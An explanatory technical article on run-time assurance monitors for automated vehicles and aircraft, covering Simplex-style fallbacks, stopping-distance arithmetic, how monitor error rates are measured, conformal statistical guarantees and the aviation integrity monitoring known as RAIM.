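An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so its monitor has to restrict what a function may do when its sensor data is in doubt. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues describe such a monitor in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, for a system that warns of nearby aircraft and calculates how to avoid them. The system relies on ADS-B, a radio signal in which aircraft broadcast their own positions. These broadcasts can be wrong or faked, so the monitor compares them with measurements from a second sensor. If the second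 sensor doesn't confirm a broadcast, the system may still issue a low-level caution, but it may not issue a warning or steer automatically to avoid the reported aircraft. If the other aircraft doesn't report its altitude, the system may suggest only horizontal manoeuvres.

At worst, this system switches itself off, which is acceptable because a pilot is flying in good visibility and can look out of the window. Torens and colleagues limit the design to functions that can fail this way without danger. In an air taxi with no pilot, switching off the only system that detects other aircraft would be unsafe.

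### A verified function in reserve

Engineers call the pattern behind these designs run-time assurance. It has four parts. A complex function, such as a trained driving network, does the normal work. A monitor checks its behaviour, and a simpler, verified function can take over. A switch determines which function controls the machine. The pattern comes from the Simplex architecture. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while they ran.

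*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the pattern's purpose as limiting the complex function's authority to situations in which the safety assumptions hold. The pattern does not make the function itself more reliable. Engineers then have to verify the monitor, the simpler function and the switch, which is a much smaller task than verifying a neural network. They also have to make sure the simpler function can work when the machine needs it, since a car halfway through overtaking may have nowhere to pull in. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites methods that check whether a fallback is feasible before the car begins a manoeuvre.

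*Synergistic Simplex* applies the pattern to obstacle detection. Its verified part is the classical lidar algorithm whose detection limits Bansal, Kim and colleagues worked out in 2022. The algorithm is guaranteed to detect an obstacle of height $y$ at distance $x$ if

$$y \ge kx + b,$$

where $k$ and $b$ depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. An obstacle of height $y$ is therefore detectable from at most $(y-b)/k$ metres away, and the car must be able to stop within that distance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $k$ is 0.02, $b$ is 0.1 metres and the obstacle is 0.7 metres high. The guarantee then begins at 30 metres, and a car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared without any delay may drive at up to 19 metres per second (68 kilometres per hour).

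Perception Simplex, the earlier version, made the car stop fully for any obstacle that the trained network had missed, even one in the next lane. The new version brakes for missed obstacles in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores the rest. If the car's planner can accept obstacles as constraints, the verified part tells the planner about the missed obstacle and lets it propose a new path before braking. The car follows that path only if it passes the same safety check. Bansal and colleagues tested the lane rules and the replanning separately, in different simulators.

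The verified part relies on the trained network's lane detection to determine which lane an obstacle is in, although safety standards normally prohibit using such unverified information. Bansal and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds as long as lane detection is correct. They treat lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output. But in their experiment one network produced both outputs from the same sensor data, so a single cause, such as glare, could corrupt both. Their formulas show that if both fail, the new version can be riskier than the old one.

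The guarantee also assumes that obstacles stand still and that every sensor works. A consistency monitor could help check that the sensors work, for example by detecting a misaligned lidar.

### The Connected Dependability Cage

*Connected Dependability Cage* describes several levels of response. At the first level, several trained models each produce an object list, and the Function Monitor compares the lists inside the speed-dependent Safe Zone. A majority of the models must confirm an object before it goes into the fused result. If one model deviates too far, a voter excludes it and the car keeps driving using the remaining models.

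The second level is for unfamiliar scenes, where all the trained models may be wrong at once. A second monitor, the Anomaly Monitor, tests whether the camera image is familiar. It is meant to react to unknown objects and to known objects that behave unusually, such as a cyclist doing a wheelie. If it raises an alarm, a switch replaces all the trained models with a fixed program. This program groups the lidar points into clusters and compares their sizes and shapes with set rules, using rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. The car can then continue under restrictions or come to a controlled stop.

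Operators at a remote control centre handle problems the car can't solve itself. They see the live camera and lidar data and can change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, drive the car remotely or send someone to it.

The engineers tested the two monitors on their Volkswagen in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany, with one camera model and one lidar model. In the first test, they attached a poster of a car to a box and put it in the Volkswagen's path. The camera model classified the poster as a truck. The lidar returned a few points from it, but the lidar model did not assign them a class. When the poster came within the Safe Zone, the Function Monitor raised an alarm and the car made an emergency stop.

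In the second test, a person lay on the road in front of the car. The camera model had learned to recognise pedestrians, but not ones lying down. The Anomaly Monitor raised an alarm, the car stopped, and the system recorded the scene. The engineers retrained the model with this recording and repeated the test. This time the model recognised a pedestrian, the monitor raised no alarm, and the car made no emergency stop.

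The repeat shows that retraining can remove a particular alarm, but the model had already seen that scene, so it might still fail to recognise a person lying in a different position or at night. The missing alarm also does not show that the car was safe. The person was still in the road, so the car's ordinary planning software now had to stop for them, and the study does not describe what that software did.

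Both tests were qualitative, so they provide no error rates. The voter had only two models, so it could not decide by majority. The engineers tested each monitor separately and did not test the switch to the fixed program. The car demonstrated only one of the responses in the design, the emergency stop.

It matters that the switch is untested because the fixed program also has weaknesses. A person lying on the road probably doesn't fit a cylinder sized for someone standing. If the program ignored clusters that match none of its shapes, the switch would make the car less safe in the scene that triggered it. The program should therefore treat every large enough cluster in the car's path as an obstacle, even if it can't classify the cluster.

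### Was it right to stop for a poster?

An emergency stop was reasonable in the car park, because a box was in the way and stopping at low speed with nobody behind does little harm. But the monitor raised the alarm because the two models classified the object differently, which is a poor reason for an emergency stop on a motorway. Suppose a lorry ahead has a large photograph of a car on its back doors. The camera model might report a car and the lidar model a lorry, but both would report a large object at the same distance. The automated car already has to keep its distance from that object, and braking hard would only endanger the traffic behind.

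Disagreement about an object's class calls for a milder response than disagreement about whether it exists. If both sensors place something solid in the car's path, the car can treat it as an obstacle and brake normally. The class still matters for predicting movement, since a truck may drive off and a box will not. Until the sensors agree on the class, the planner can assume the more dangerous one. The verified detector in *Synergistic Simplex* doesn't need to know the class because it reacts to obstacles of any kind.

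The monitor in the car park could not have made this distinction from the object lists alone, because the lidar model had not reported the box as a vehicle. It would have needed the raw lidar points, which showed that something was there.

### Graded rules for a racing car

*Toward the Cognitive-Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (Shan, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-size autonomous racing car that reached 256 kilometres per hour on a circuit in Abu Dhabi. The car combines satellite positioning, lidar, wheel sensors, an optical speed sensor and an inertial unit, which measures acceleration and rotation, into one estimate of its motion. Its safety monitor checks whether the car has a reliable estimate of its own position and speed, not whether it has detected other cars. The monitor then selects one of three modes: normal, degraded (lower speed and more cautious control)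 or emergency stop.

| Check | Degraded mode | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data | Optical speed sensor | Inertial unit, wheel sensors, or both satellite positioning and lidar |
| Comparison of speeds | – | Optical speed differs too much from wheel speed or from the estimate |
| Comparison of measurements with the estimate | Any difference above a lower threshold | Critical difference for the optical speed sensor, or for satellite positioning and lidar together |

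For the comparisons, a set share of the measurements in a sliding time window must exceed the threshold, so a single outlier has no effect. If the checks lead to different modes, the car adopts the most cautious one.

If only one of satellite positioning and lidar departs critically from the estimate, the car slows down, because the other sensor still supports its position. The car has to stop if both depart critically, because it then has no position it can trust. The monitor does not need to determine whether the two sensors or the estimate is wrong, since the car should stop in either case.

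But the rules as printed have a gap. Suppose satellite positioning drops out. The first check allows this, because lidar still provides a position. If the lidar then departs critically from the estimate, the last check doesn't trigger a stop, because it requires both sources to exceed the threshold and satellite positioning is supplying no measurements. The car only slows down, although its one remaining source of position is in serious doubt. A better rule would count a missing source as a failed one.

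Stopping safely is also difficult. The car brakes immediately and keeps its heading as far as possible. Even at its maximum braking of about three times gravity, it needs at least 86 metres to stop from top speed, and holding its heading in a bend would take it off the track. Without a reliable position estimate, however, the car can hardly follow the bend. The rule is much easier to justify on a racetrack, which has no oncoming traffic, than it would be on a public road.

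Shan and colleagues leave the thresholds to be chosen for each vehicle. Their experiments evaluated the car's driving but did not test these rules, so the rules are a useful example of a graded design but not evidence that it works.

### How much time the response needs

Whether a response comes in time is mostly a matter of arithmetic. If a car travels at speed $v$, waits for a time $t$ before braking and then brakes at a constant rate $a$, it stops after

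$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A vehicle travelling at 15 metres per second (54 kilometres per hour) and braking at 6 metres per second squared stops in 18.75 metres. Requiring half a second of continuous disagreement before braking adds 7.5 metres, for a total of 26.25. Each further tenth of a second spent processing images or building up brake pressure adds 1.5 metres.

Suppose the disagreement begins when the pedestrian is 20 metres ahead. A car that brakes immediately stops with 1.25 metres to spare, but one that waits half a second hits the pedestrian at 8.7 metres per second (31 kilometres per hour). If engineers can't extend the monitored zone to allow for the wait, they have to lower the car's speed. With a 20-metre zone, the half-second wait reduces the maximum speed from 56 to 46 kilometres per hour.

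The car can brake gently while it waits. If it brakes at 2 metres per second squared from the first sign of disagreement, then brakes hard once the half second is over, it stops after 23.6 metres instead of 26.25. It would still hit the pedestrian at 20 metres, but at a lower speed of 24 kilometres per hour. Gentle braking is also easier to tolerate than an emergency stop when the alarm is false, so it can start on weaker evidence. How often passengers would feel unnecessary braking depends on the false-alarm rate. The controller in the simulated factory similarly stops more robots the longer the disagreement lasts.

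When its sensors disagree, a car can wait longer before excluding a sensor than before braking. Excluding a sensor by mistake removes evidence that the monitor may need later, and a car that has already slowed down has more time to find out which sensor is wrong.

### Ending the fallback

A fallback also needs a rule for when it ends, because an alarm can stop while the danger remains, as it did with the deer. The racing car's printed rules set the mode from the current time window alone, so degraded mode ends as soon as the measurements look normal again, even if the danger remains.

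A safer rule would require agreement to last much longer than the disagreement that triggered the alarm. It should also require an explanation of what happened to any object that caused the alarm, for example that both sensors now show an empty road where it was. If the object has only left one sensor's field of view, the car should stay cautious. In *Connected Dependability Cage*, once a remote operator has taken over, the car regains control only after the operator confirms that the problem is solved. This prevents a premature restart but is too slow for brief disagreements in traffic, which the car has to resolve by itself.

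## Can testing show how often the monitor fails?

The monitor's error rates affect how often a car brakes for no reason and how often it drives on towards a pedestrian it has missed. Engineers can estimate these rates by testing, but the most dangerous failures are supposed to be very rare, and a test that contains few or none of them gives little information about how often they happen.

### Why accuracy misleads

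To test a monitor, engineers need to know when perception was wrong, which they can determine from recordings labelled by people or from a simulator that supplies the true positions. They can then calculate the share of dangerous perception errors that the monitor missed (the missed-detection rate) and the share of checks with adequate perception in which it raised an alarm (the false-alarm rate).

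Accuracy, the share of all checks on which the monitor was right, does not show how often it misses errors or how often it raises false alarms. This was a problem in the Apollo experiment, and it gets worse as errors become rarer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that perception makes a dangerous error in one of every 100,000 checks. The monitor catches 95% of these errors and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 other checks. Its accuracy is 99.990%. A monitor that never raised an alarm would score higher, at 99.999%, because it would be wrong only when an error occurred.

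A high share of caught errors can mislead too. *TRIM* tested its monitor of a lidar detector on 6,019 frames from nuScenes. In 15.25% of them, the detector had missed a road user in the corridor ahead of the car or misplaced one by more than 3 metres. One baseline, which used the detector's own confidence, caught 98.4% of these bad frames, but only because it raised an alarm on almost every frame, including 99% of the good ones.

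The best version of the new monitor could catch 80% of the bad frames if it also raised false alarms on 50.2% of the good ones, or 95% if it raised them on 75.9%. At the 95% setting, about 18% of its alarms would be correct, barely more than the 15% expected from random alarms.

### From checks to hours

A low false-alarm rate per check can still produce frequent false alarms, because a monitor makes many checks. At ten checks a second it makes 36,000 an hour, so one false alarm per 10,000 checks comes to 3.6 an hour. If the monitor compares ten objects at each check and each comparison has that rate, the total is about 36 an hour. With only one comparison per check, the rate would have to be one in 36 million to average one false alarm in 1,000 hours.

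These figures count failed checks, which often come in groups, so three or four in a row may cause only one braking manoeuvre. Engineers should therefore also count how many times an hour the fallback starts and how long it lasts.

With the invented numbers above, perception makes 0.36 dangerous errors an hour. The monitor catches 0.34 an hour and raises 3.6 false alarms an hour, so only about one alarm in twelve is real.

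False alarms on the road are easy to count because the machine reacts and someone can check the recording afterwards. A missed detection triggers no reaction, so it goes unnoticed unless it causes an accident or someone labels the recording later.

### Safety gained and availability lost

Even good rates per check don't show that a monitor prevents accidents. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that depend on what happens after the check. Let $S$ be a score for how safe the outcome is and $M$ a score for how well the machine does its job, both averaged over the operational design domain. Then

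$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Safety Gain} &= S_{\text{with monitor}} - S_{\text{without}}\\
\text{Residual Hazard} &= S_{\text{perfect perception}} - S_{\text{with monitor}}\\
\text{Availability Cost} &= M_{\text{without}} - M_{\text{with monitor}}
\end{aligned}$$

Safety Gain and Residual Hazard add up to the system's hazard without the monitor, so their sum must be the same for every monitor tested on the same system and data.

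Guerin and colleagues tried the measures on a simulated car with a camera-based pedestrian detector. A pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while smoke, sun flare, image noise or another disturbance degraded the picture. The monitor checked for low contrast and for objects that appeared too suddenly to be plausible, and any alarm stopped the car.

The monitor performed much better on individual frames than over whole runs. The detector made a mistake in 24.7% of frames, and the monitor caught about three quarters of these while raising false alarms in only 6.5% of all frames. But 15% of the 53 runs would have ended in a collision without the monitor, and it prevented only half of those collisions. It also reduced the car's availability by 80%.

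That loss is so large partly because any alarm ended the run, so a single early false alarm lost all the remaining frames. With the same monitor, a fallback that let the car continue after a few seconds would have lost fewer frames. Availability Cost therefore describes a monitor and its fallback together, and engineers have to measure it again if they change either.

A false alarm can also reduce safety. In another experiment, a drone had to find an emergency landing place, and the monitor caught 80.5% of the unsafe candidates. But it removed only about a third of the hazard, measured by where the drone would have landed. It sometimes rejected the only safe landing place.

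### A guarantee without a model of the errors

Balakrishnan and colleagues give a formal statistical guarantee for their simulated factory. It comes from conformal prediction, which assumes no particular shape for the error distribution. The method requires only that the calibration runs and the new run be exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely.

Give each run a score, where a higher score is worse. Let $R_1, \dots, R_k$ be the scores of $k$ calibration runs and $R_0$ the score of a new run. If the runs are exchangeable, the new run is equally likely to have any rank among all $k+1$, from best to worst. The probability that it is among the $p$ best is therefore $p/(k+1)$. (Ties can only help.) If $C$ is the $p$-th smallest calibration score, it follows that

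$$P(R_0 \le C) \ge \frac{p}{k+1}.$$

For a failure probability of at most $\varepsilon$, the right-hand side must be at least $1-\varepsilon$, so engineers choose

$$p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 calibration runs and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, for example, $p$ is 19. The new run has a 1 in 20 chance of being the worst of the twenty, so the highest of the 19 calibration scores is a valid limit with 95% probability.

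### The factory's 1,000 runs

Balakrishnan and colleagues used this method on their 1,000 simulated one-minute runs to check their choice of tolerance. They tested the property that if a worker's tag and the camera had agreed to within 0.05 metres for the last half second, the reported position had been within 0.8 metres of the true one throughout that time. The printed formula omits the requirement that this hold at every moment of a run, but they presumably intended it.

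The study uses $\delta$ for both the tolerance (0.05 metres) and the failure probability (0.05). Here, $\delta$ denotes only the tolerance, and $\varepsilon$ denotes the failure probability.

A run's score is the negative of the smallest margin by which it satisfied the property, across all moments and workers. A score below zero means the property held. With $k = 1000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, $p$ is 951, and the 951st smallest score was $-0.098$. That score is below zero, so a new run satisfies the property with a probability of at least 95%.

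This result is weaker than it may seem, because a 5% failure probability per one-minute run allows an average of three failed runs an hour. The remaining 49 calibration runs had scores of $-0.098$ or higher, and the guarantee would hold even if the property had failed in all of them. The property also allows a position error 16 times the tolerance, so the virtual fences around the robots would need an extra 80 centimetres.

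The property concerns only moments when the two sources agree, so a monitor that always raised an alarm would satisfy it in every run. The algorithm as printed would report a permanent disagreement for anyone walking at a normal pace. The guarantee therefore has to come with a false-alarm rate, which the study does not report.

The simulator also makes the property easy to satisfy, because random noise is the tags' only error. If the typical noise were 20 centimetres, both sources could be 80 centimetres off only when the tag's error was four times its usual size and the camera made nearly the same mistake. In a real factory, a metal rack could block the radio signal and hide part of the worker from the camera, causing errors in both at once. The simulated tags don't have errors of that sort, so more runs wouldn't produce them.

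### One failure in a billion hours

Could more runs support a stronger claim? The rank $p$ can't be larger than $k$, because there is no score beyond the worst one. This gives

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

With 1,000 runs, the method can't show that the failure probability is below 1/1,001 per run, even if no run fails. For one-minute runs, that is about one failure every 17 hours.

Suppose the target is one failure in a billion hours. Engineers would need about a billion hours of testing, or 60 billion one-minute runs. Longer runs would reduce the number of runs but not the total time. Ten thousand simulators running around the clock in real time would take more than eleven years, and the result would be the monitor's failure rate in the simulator, not in the factory.

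The classical approach needs even more testing. If $n$ independent runs produce no failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about $3/n$. Meeting the same target this way takes three billion hours without a failure. Similarly, Antonante and colleagues note that showing safety through road testing would take billions of miles, and that engineers would have to start again after every software update.

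The monitor has to be very reliable even though it matters only when perception fails. Suppose perception makes one dangerous error in 1,000 hours. To keep undetected errors down to one in a billion hours, the monitor can miss only one dangerous error in a million. Testing this requires at least a million dangerous errors, which would take a billion hours to collect at the natural rate.

Engineers can collect errors faster by provoking them, as in the Apollo scenes with overturned trucks and hidden pedestrians. This is the practical way to test a monitor, but it measures only how well the monitor handles those scenes. To turn the result into a rate per hour, engineers must also know how often each kind of scene occurs and whether the provoked errors resemble natural ones. The rate will still omit any error that nobody thought to provoke.

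### What the average leaves out

The conformal guarantee is an average over the calibration runs that engineers might have drawn. If they repeated the factory study many times, each time with a new set of 1,000 runs, the true coverage of the resulting limits would average 95%, and most sets would give coverage between about 93.6% and 96.4%. Using more runs in each set would narrow this range.

A more important limitation is that the guarantee averages over the new runs. If a worker kneels behind a machine in 4% of runs, and the property fails every time this happens, a 95% guarantee can still hold even though it gives that worker no protection.

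More data of the same kind would not help the kneeling worker. Engineers would have to calibrate separately on enough runs with kneeling workers to get a useful guarantee.

### When operation differs from calibration

Simulated workers follow random paths that avoid collisions, while real ones stop to talk, carry boxes and gather around a broken machine. Simulated and real runs are therefore not exchangeable, and the guarantee does not apply. Researchers have developed several ways to handle such changes.

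If only the mix of conditions changes, engineers can give more weight to the calibration runs that resemble operation. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) uses this method, weighted conformal prediction, to classify the behaviour of systems over time. However, the result then depends more heavily on fewer runs. If fog makes up 1% of 1,000 calibration runs but 20% of winter operation, ten runs receive a fifth of the weight.

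Another way is to assume a limit on how much operation differs from calibration and widen the prediction margins to allow for it. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes how this keeps the guarantee valid within that limit. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same idea to monitor simulated drone swarms.

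Engineers need more calibration runs if they allow for a difference between the simulator and operation. They can measure this difference by total variation distance, the largest amount by which the probability of any event can change. If this distance is at most $\eta$, a failure that has probability $\varepsilon_0$ in the simulator has probability at most $\varepsilon_0 + \eta$ in operation. For a target of 5% and an assumed change of 4 percentage points, the failure probability in the simulator can be at most 1%, which raises the minimum number of calibration runs from 19 to about 100.

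The assumed change also has to be smaller than the target, so for a target of one in a billion, the simulator would have to match reality to within one part in a billion. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that engineers often don't know the size of the change in advance.

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use a method that adapts during operation and needs no limit on the change. After each step, the monitor adjusts its working failure probability $\varepsilon_t$:

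$$\varepsilon_{t+1} = \varepsilon_t + \gamma(\varepsilon - e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the last prediction fell outside its margin and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. An error lowers $\varepsilon_t$, which widens the next margin. Over a long time, the share of errors approaches the target $\varepsilon$ under any conditions.

The tests used two simulated cars, one avoiding the walls of a corridor and the other avoiding traffic on a racetrack. The monitors predicted collisions five steps ahead. For each method, the table gives the share of collisions it predicted, then the share of its alarms that were correct.

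| Method | Five laser beams missing | Noisy laser data | Five other cars instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without a margin | 48% / 100% | 79% / 97% | 82% / 71% |
| Ordinary conformal | 56% / 85% | 90% / 79% | 90% / 67% |
| Conformal with an assumed limit on change | 45% / 87% | 63% / 87% | 77% / 71% |
| Adaptive | 56% / 92% | 96% / 61% | 97% / 54% |
| Adaptive, with retraining on new data | 94% / 76% | 98% / 79% | 98% / 59% |

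The adaptive method caught more collisions in two of the three conditions, but it also raised more false alarms. With missing laser beams, it caught no more than the ordinary method until the researchers also retrained the predictor. The conditions had changed by more than 10 percentage points in total variation distance, which exceeded the permitted failure probability, so the method that assumes a limit on this change could give no guarantee.

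The adaptive guarantee also tightens slowly. With the study's settings, it limits the share of errors after $T$ steps to 10% plus $21/T$, which is about 20% for the longest corridor runs (200 steps). All of these errors could happen in the same dangerous place without violating the guarantee. In the experiments, the share of safe outcomes dropped suddenly where the track was hard to drive, such as at sharp corners.

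A more basic obstacle for a consistency monitor is that the adaptive method needs feedback after each step on whether it was wrong. Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor has the exact positions of the car and all obstacles, so it only has to wait five steps to check. If a car's camera and lidar both miss a pedestrian, the method gets no signal that they were wrong, so it would adapt as if they had been right.

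### A bound for the diagnostic graph

The diagnostic-graph monitor has a different kind of guarantee. Antonante and colleagues limit its average number of mistakes per snapshot, counting both overlooked faults and faults that don't exist. With $N$ failure modes, a snapshot can have between 0 and $N$ mistakes. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of $n$ independent values in that range can be from the true average $h$:

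$$P\big(|h - \hat h| \ge t\big) \le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{2nt^2}{N^2}\right),$$

where $\hat h$ is the average in the test. Setting the right-hand side equal to $\varepsilon$ and solving for $t$ gives, with confidence $1-\varepsilon$,

$$h \le \hat h + N\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{2n}}.$$

In the Apollo experiment, $N$ was 16 and $n$ was 165. At 95% confidence, the last term is $16\sqrt{3.69/330}$, or about 1.7 mistakes. The best method, the factor graph, made about 1.1 mistakes per snapshot in the test, so the upper bound on its true average is about 2.8.

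The study describes its plots as showing that most methods should make fewer than one mistake with high probability, which doesn't fit these values. The plots treat outputs and modules separately, which lowers the bounds, but they remain above one. The formula gives about 1.7 mistakes in total for the 12 output failure modes and about 1.1 for the 4 module failure modes. The bounds would fall below one if $n$ were 1,650, the total number of snapshots. But the researchers used 80% of those to train the methods, and the bound does not hold for training data.

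The snapshots, taken 0.3 seconds apart, are not independent either. All 1,650 together cover just over eight minutes of simulated driving. If the 165 test snapshots contained only as much information as 41 independent ones, the added term would double to 3.4 mistakes.

Reducing that term to 0.1 would require about 47,000 independent snapshots. Even then, the bound would apply only to the mix of difficult scenes in the test, and wrongly flagging the radar as faulty would count the same as overlooking a pedestrian.

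### Reliability by situation

An average over all conditions can hide a condition in which perception hardly works. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, therefore divide the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dawn, and estimate a component's reliability in each. They start from an assumption worth two observations, one success and one failure. If the detector then finds $r$ objects and misses $s$, the estimated share it finds is

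$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}.$$

They applied this to a camera detector, YOLOv12, on images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving recordings. These are the results for people:

| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

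The overall figure cannot be applied to fog at dawn or dusk, even though it looks precise. The 25% estimate is also uncertain. It is based on only 22 people, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 44%. That range assumes the misses were independent, and it should be wider if several of the people were in the same picture.

Herd and colleagues also combine the estimates for each situation into one overall estimate, weighted by how often each situation occurs. For people, its stated uncertainty is 21 times that of the simple average, but both are well below 1%. The separate estimates are more useful because they help engineers decide where to collect more data and in which conditions the machine shouldn't operate.

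Herd and colleagues discuss several limits of their method. It assumes a constant failure rate within each situation and gives old data as much weight as new data, so the estimate can become overconfident if performance changes. It counts a missed pedestrian in the distance the same as one directly ahead. The number of situations also grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 combinations, most of which would have little or no data. The method also doesn't cover situations that nobody has defined.

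Engineers could keep the same kind of records for a consistency monitor by counting the objects that both sensors missed in each situation. But joint misses are rarer than single ones, so estimating their rate equally well would take more data.

A machine could also use such estimates while it runs. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) trained a monitor on 6,127 BDD100K images to predict from weather, place, time of day and image quality whether a camera detector would miss something. The monitor sorted the images into ten groups of conditions. The researchers excluded the two groups it linked to unreliable detection, then tested it on the rest, which covered 87% of 2,626 further images.

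For missed objects of any kind, the monitor's Safety Gain was 0.018, compared with 0.202 for a monitor that raised alarms at random. Two other learned monitors scored 0.185 and 0.193, no better than the random one. The random monitor has a high Safety Gain because it raises many alarms, and its Availability Cost was 0.236, compared with 0.014 for the new monitor.

The results for hazardous misses, where the detector missed a car in the region directly ahead, matter more. The new monitor's Safety Gain for these was zero, so it caught none of them. Salvi and colleagues conclude that it can still be an effective safeguard because it leaves little residual hazard and rarely interferes. But the residual hazard was low because hazardous misses were rare to begin with, and the monitor did not reduce it.

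The published numbers are also inconsistent with each other. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor, but for misses of any kind the sum ranges from 0.40 to 0.47. Small differences between the monitors therefore mean little.

The result for hazardous misses comes from only about eleven images. The monitor caught none of them, which is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 24%. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 99% of hazardous misses, engineers would need to test it on about 300 independent ones, and it would have to catch them all. At the rate hazardous misses occurred in this test, that would take about 60,000 labelled images from the same conditions.

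## What do aviation authorities ask for?

Aviation has relied for decades on a consistency monitor called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which has a far stricter error limit than any perception monitor tested so far. RAIM runs inside an aircraft's satellite navigation receiver, where it compares the signals from different satellites and warns the pilot if they are inconsistent.

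### How a receiver checks its satellites

To find its position, a receiver has to solve for four unknowns: three coordinates and the error of its own clock. Each satellite contributes one measured distance. Four satellites are just enough to calculate a position, but that position fits all four distances perfectly even if one of them is wrong. A fifth satellite provides a check. The receiver calculates the position that fits all the distances best and adds up what is left over:

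$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{r_i^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the difference between the measured and the calculated distance to satellite $i$, and $\sigma$ is the typical error of a healthy signal. As in the residual test for a camera and a lidar, engineers derive the threshold from a chosen false-alarm rate, here using a chi-square distribution with $n-4$ degrees of freedom. With five satellites, a receiver can detect that one signal is wrong, and with six it can identify which one.

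Three numbers define how good the monitoring has to be. The alert limit is the largest position error that is safe in the current phase of flight. The time to alert is the longest permitted delay between the error exceeding that limit and the alarm. The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the limit and no alarm comes in time. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, sets these values in Annex 10 to its founding convention:

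| Phase of flight | Horizontal alert limit | Time to alert | Integrity risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over oceans and remote areas | 7.4 km | 5 minutes | $10^{-7}$ per hour |
| Near an airport | 1.85 km | 15 seconds | $10^{-7}$ per hour |
| Approach without vertical guidance | 556 m | 10 seconds | $10^{-7}$ per hour |
| Approach with basic vertical guidance | 40 m | 10 seconds | $2 \times 10^{-7}$ per approach |

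RAIM generally covers the first three rows, while the fourth usually needs corrections from a network of ground stations. An integrity risk of $10^{-7}$ per hour allows one undetected error in ten million hours. The statistical guarantee for the simulated factory allowed an average of three failed runs an hour.

Designers reach such a small number by multiplying two larger ones. They assume that a dangerous fault affects one of the satellites in use about once in 10,000 hours, and they require the receiver to miss no more than one such fault in 1,000. The requirement on the receiver is modest enough that engineers can test it by simulating a few thousand faults.

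The receiver also checks whether the satellites' current positions make its consistency check strong enough to rely on. It uses those positions to calculate a protection level, which the position error is very unlikely to exceed without an alarm. If the satellites are bunched in one part of the sky, the protection level may exceed the alert limit. The receiver then reports that RAIM is unavailable, even if all the signals agree.

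### Where the precedent stops

Designers of a perception monitor can reuse the chi-square test, but not the reasoning that derives an integrity risk from it, because that reasoning depends on a known and very low fault rate. Engineers know roughly how often navigation satellites fail because similar designs have been in orbit for decades. A neural network's error rate is much higher and changes with distance, weather and the type of object. Cao and colleagues' camera detector missed 18.7% of the objects within 10 metres by their strict measure.

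The errors that are dangerous in RAIM's use are also much larger than normal ones. Its alert limit of 556 metres is more than a hundred times the 4.9 metres within which a smartphone can usually locate itself under open sky. A car has no such margin, because a normal camera error can already endanger a pedestrian.

The basic form of RAIM assumes that only one satellite fails at a time, which is reasonable for separate machines thousands of kilometres apart. But cameras and lidars on the same car miss the same objects more often than they would by chance. Satellite signals can also fail together, since someone who imitates all the satellites consistently can shift the calculated position without creating any contradiction. In late 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA)'s *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS) Addendum to Volume I (2023-2025)* (2025) widened part of the agency's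 safety plan to include interference with satellite navigation.

The hardest assumption to replace is that every source measures the same quantity. Each satellite in use supplies a distance, so a fault appears as a difference between numbers. If both detectors overlook a pedestrian, there are no numbers to compare. No one can calculate a protection level for a neural network either, because its worst error doesn't follow from the position of the sensors.

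### Checking one aircraft's position with two sensors

A closer precedent is the system for avoiding nearby aircraft that Torens and colleagues analyse. It may issue a warning based on another aircraft's ADS-B broadcast only if a second sensor confirms the broadcast. This sensor, called active surveillance, sends a radio query to the other aircraft and uses the delay of the reply to calculate the distance. The rule comes from a 2017 white paper on the position of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so at least one aviation authority has already asked for agreement between sensors.

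DO-365B, a technical standard from the US aviation standards body RTCA, sets the tolerances. The two distances may differ by up to a quarter of a nautical mile (463 metres) and the two altitudes by up to 200 feet (61 metres). Beyond one nautical mile, the directions may differ by up to 45 degrees. The two measurements must be no more than 250 milliseconds apart, and the system must repeat the check every ten seconds. At the assumed maximum closing speed of 600 knots, the aircraft come about 3.1 kilometres closer between checks.

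Torens and colleagues also reproduce the error budget behind the distance check:

| Source of error | Limit |
|---|---|
| Own position | 185 m |
| Other aircraft's reported position | 185 m |
| Distance from active surveillance | 69 m |
| Delay in own position (250 ms at 600 knots) | 77 m |
| Delay in the broadcast (600 ms at 600 knots) | 185 m |
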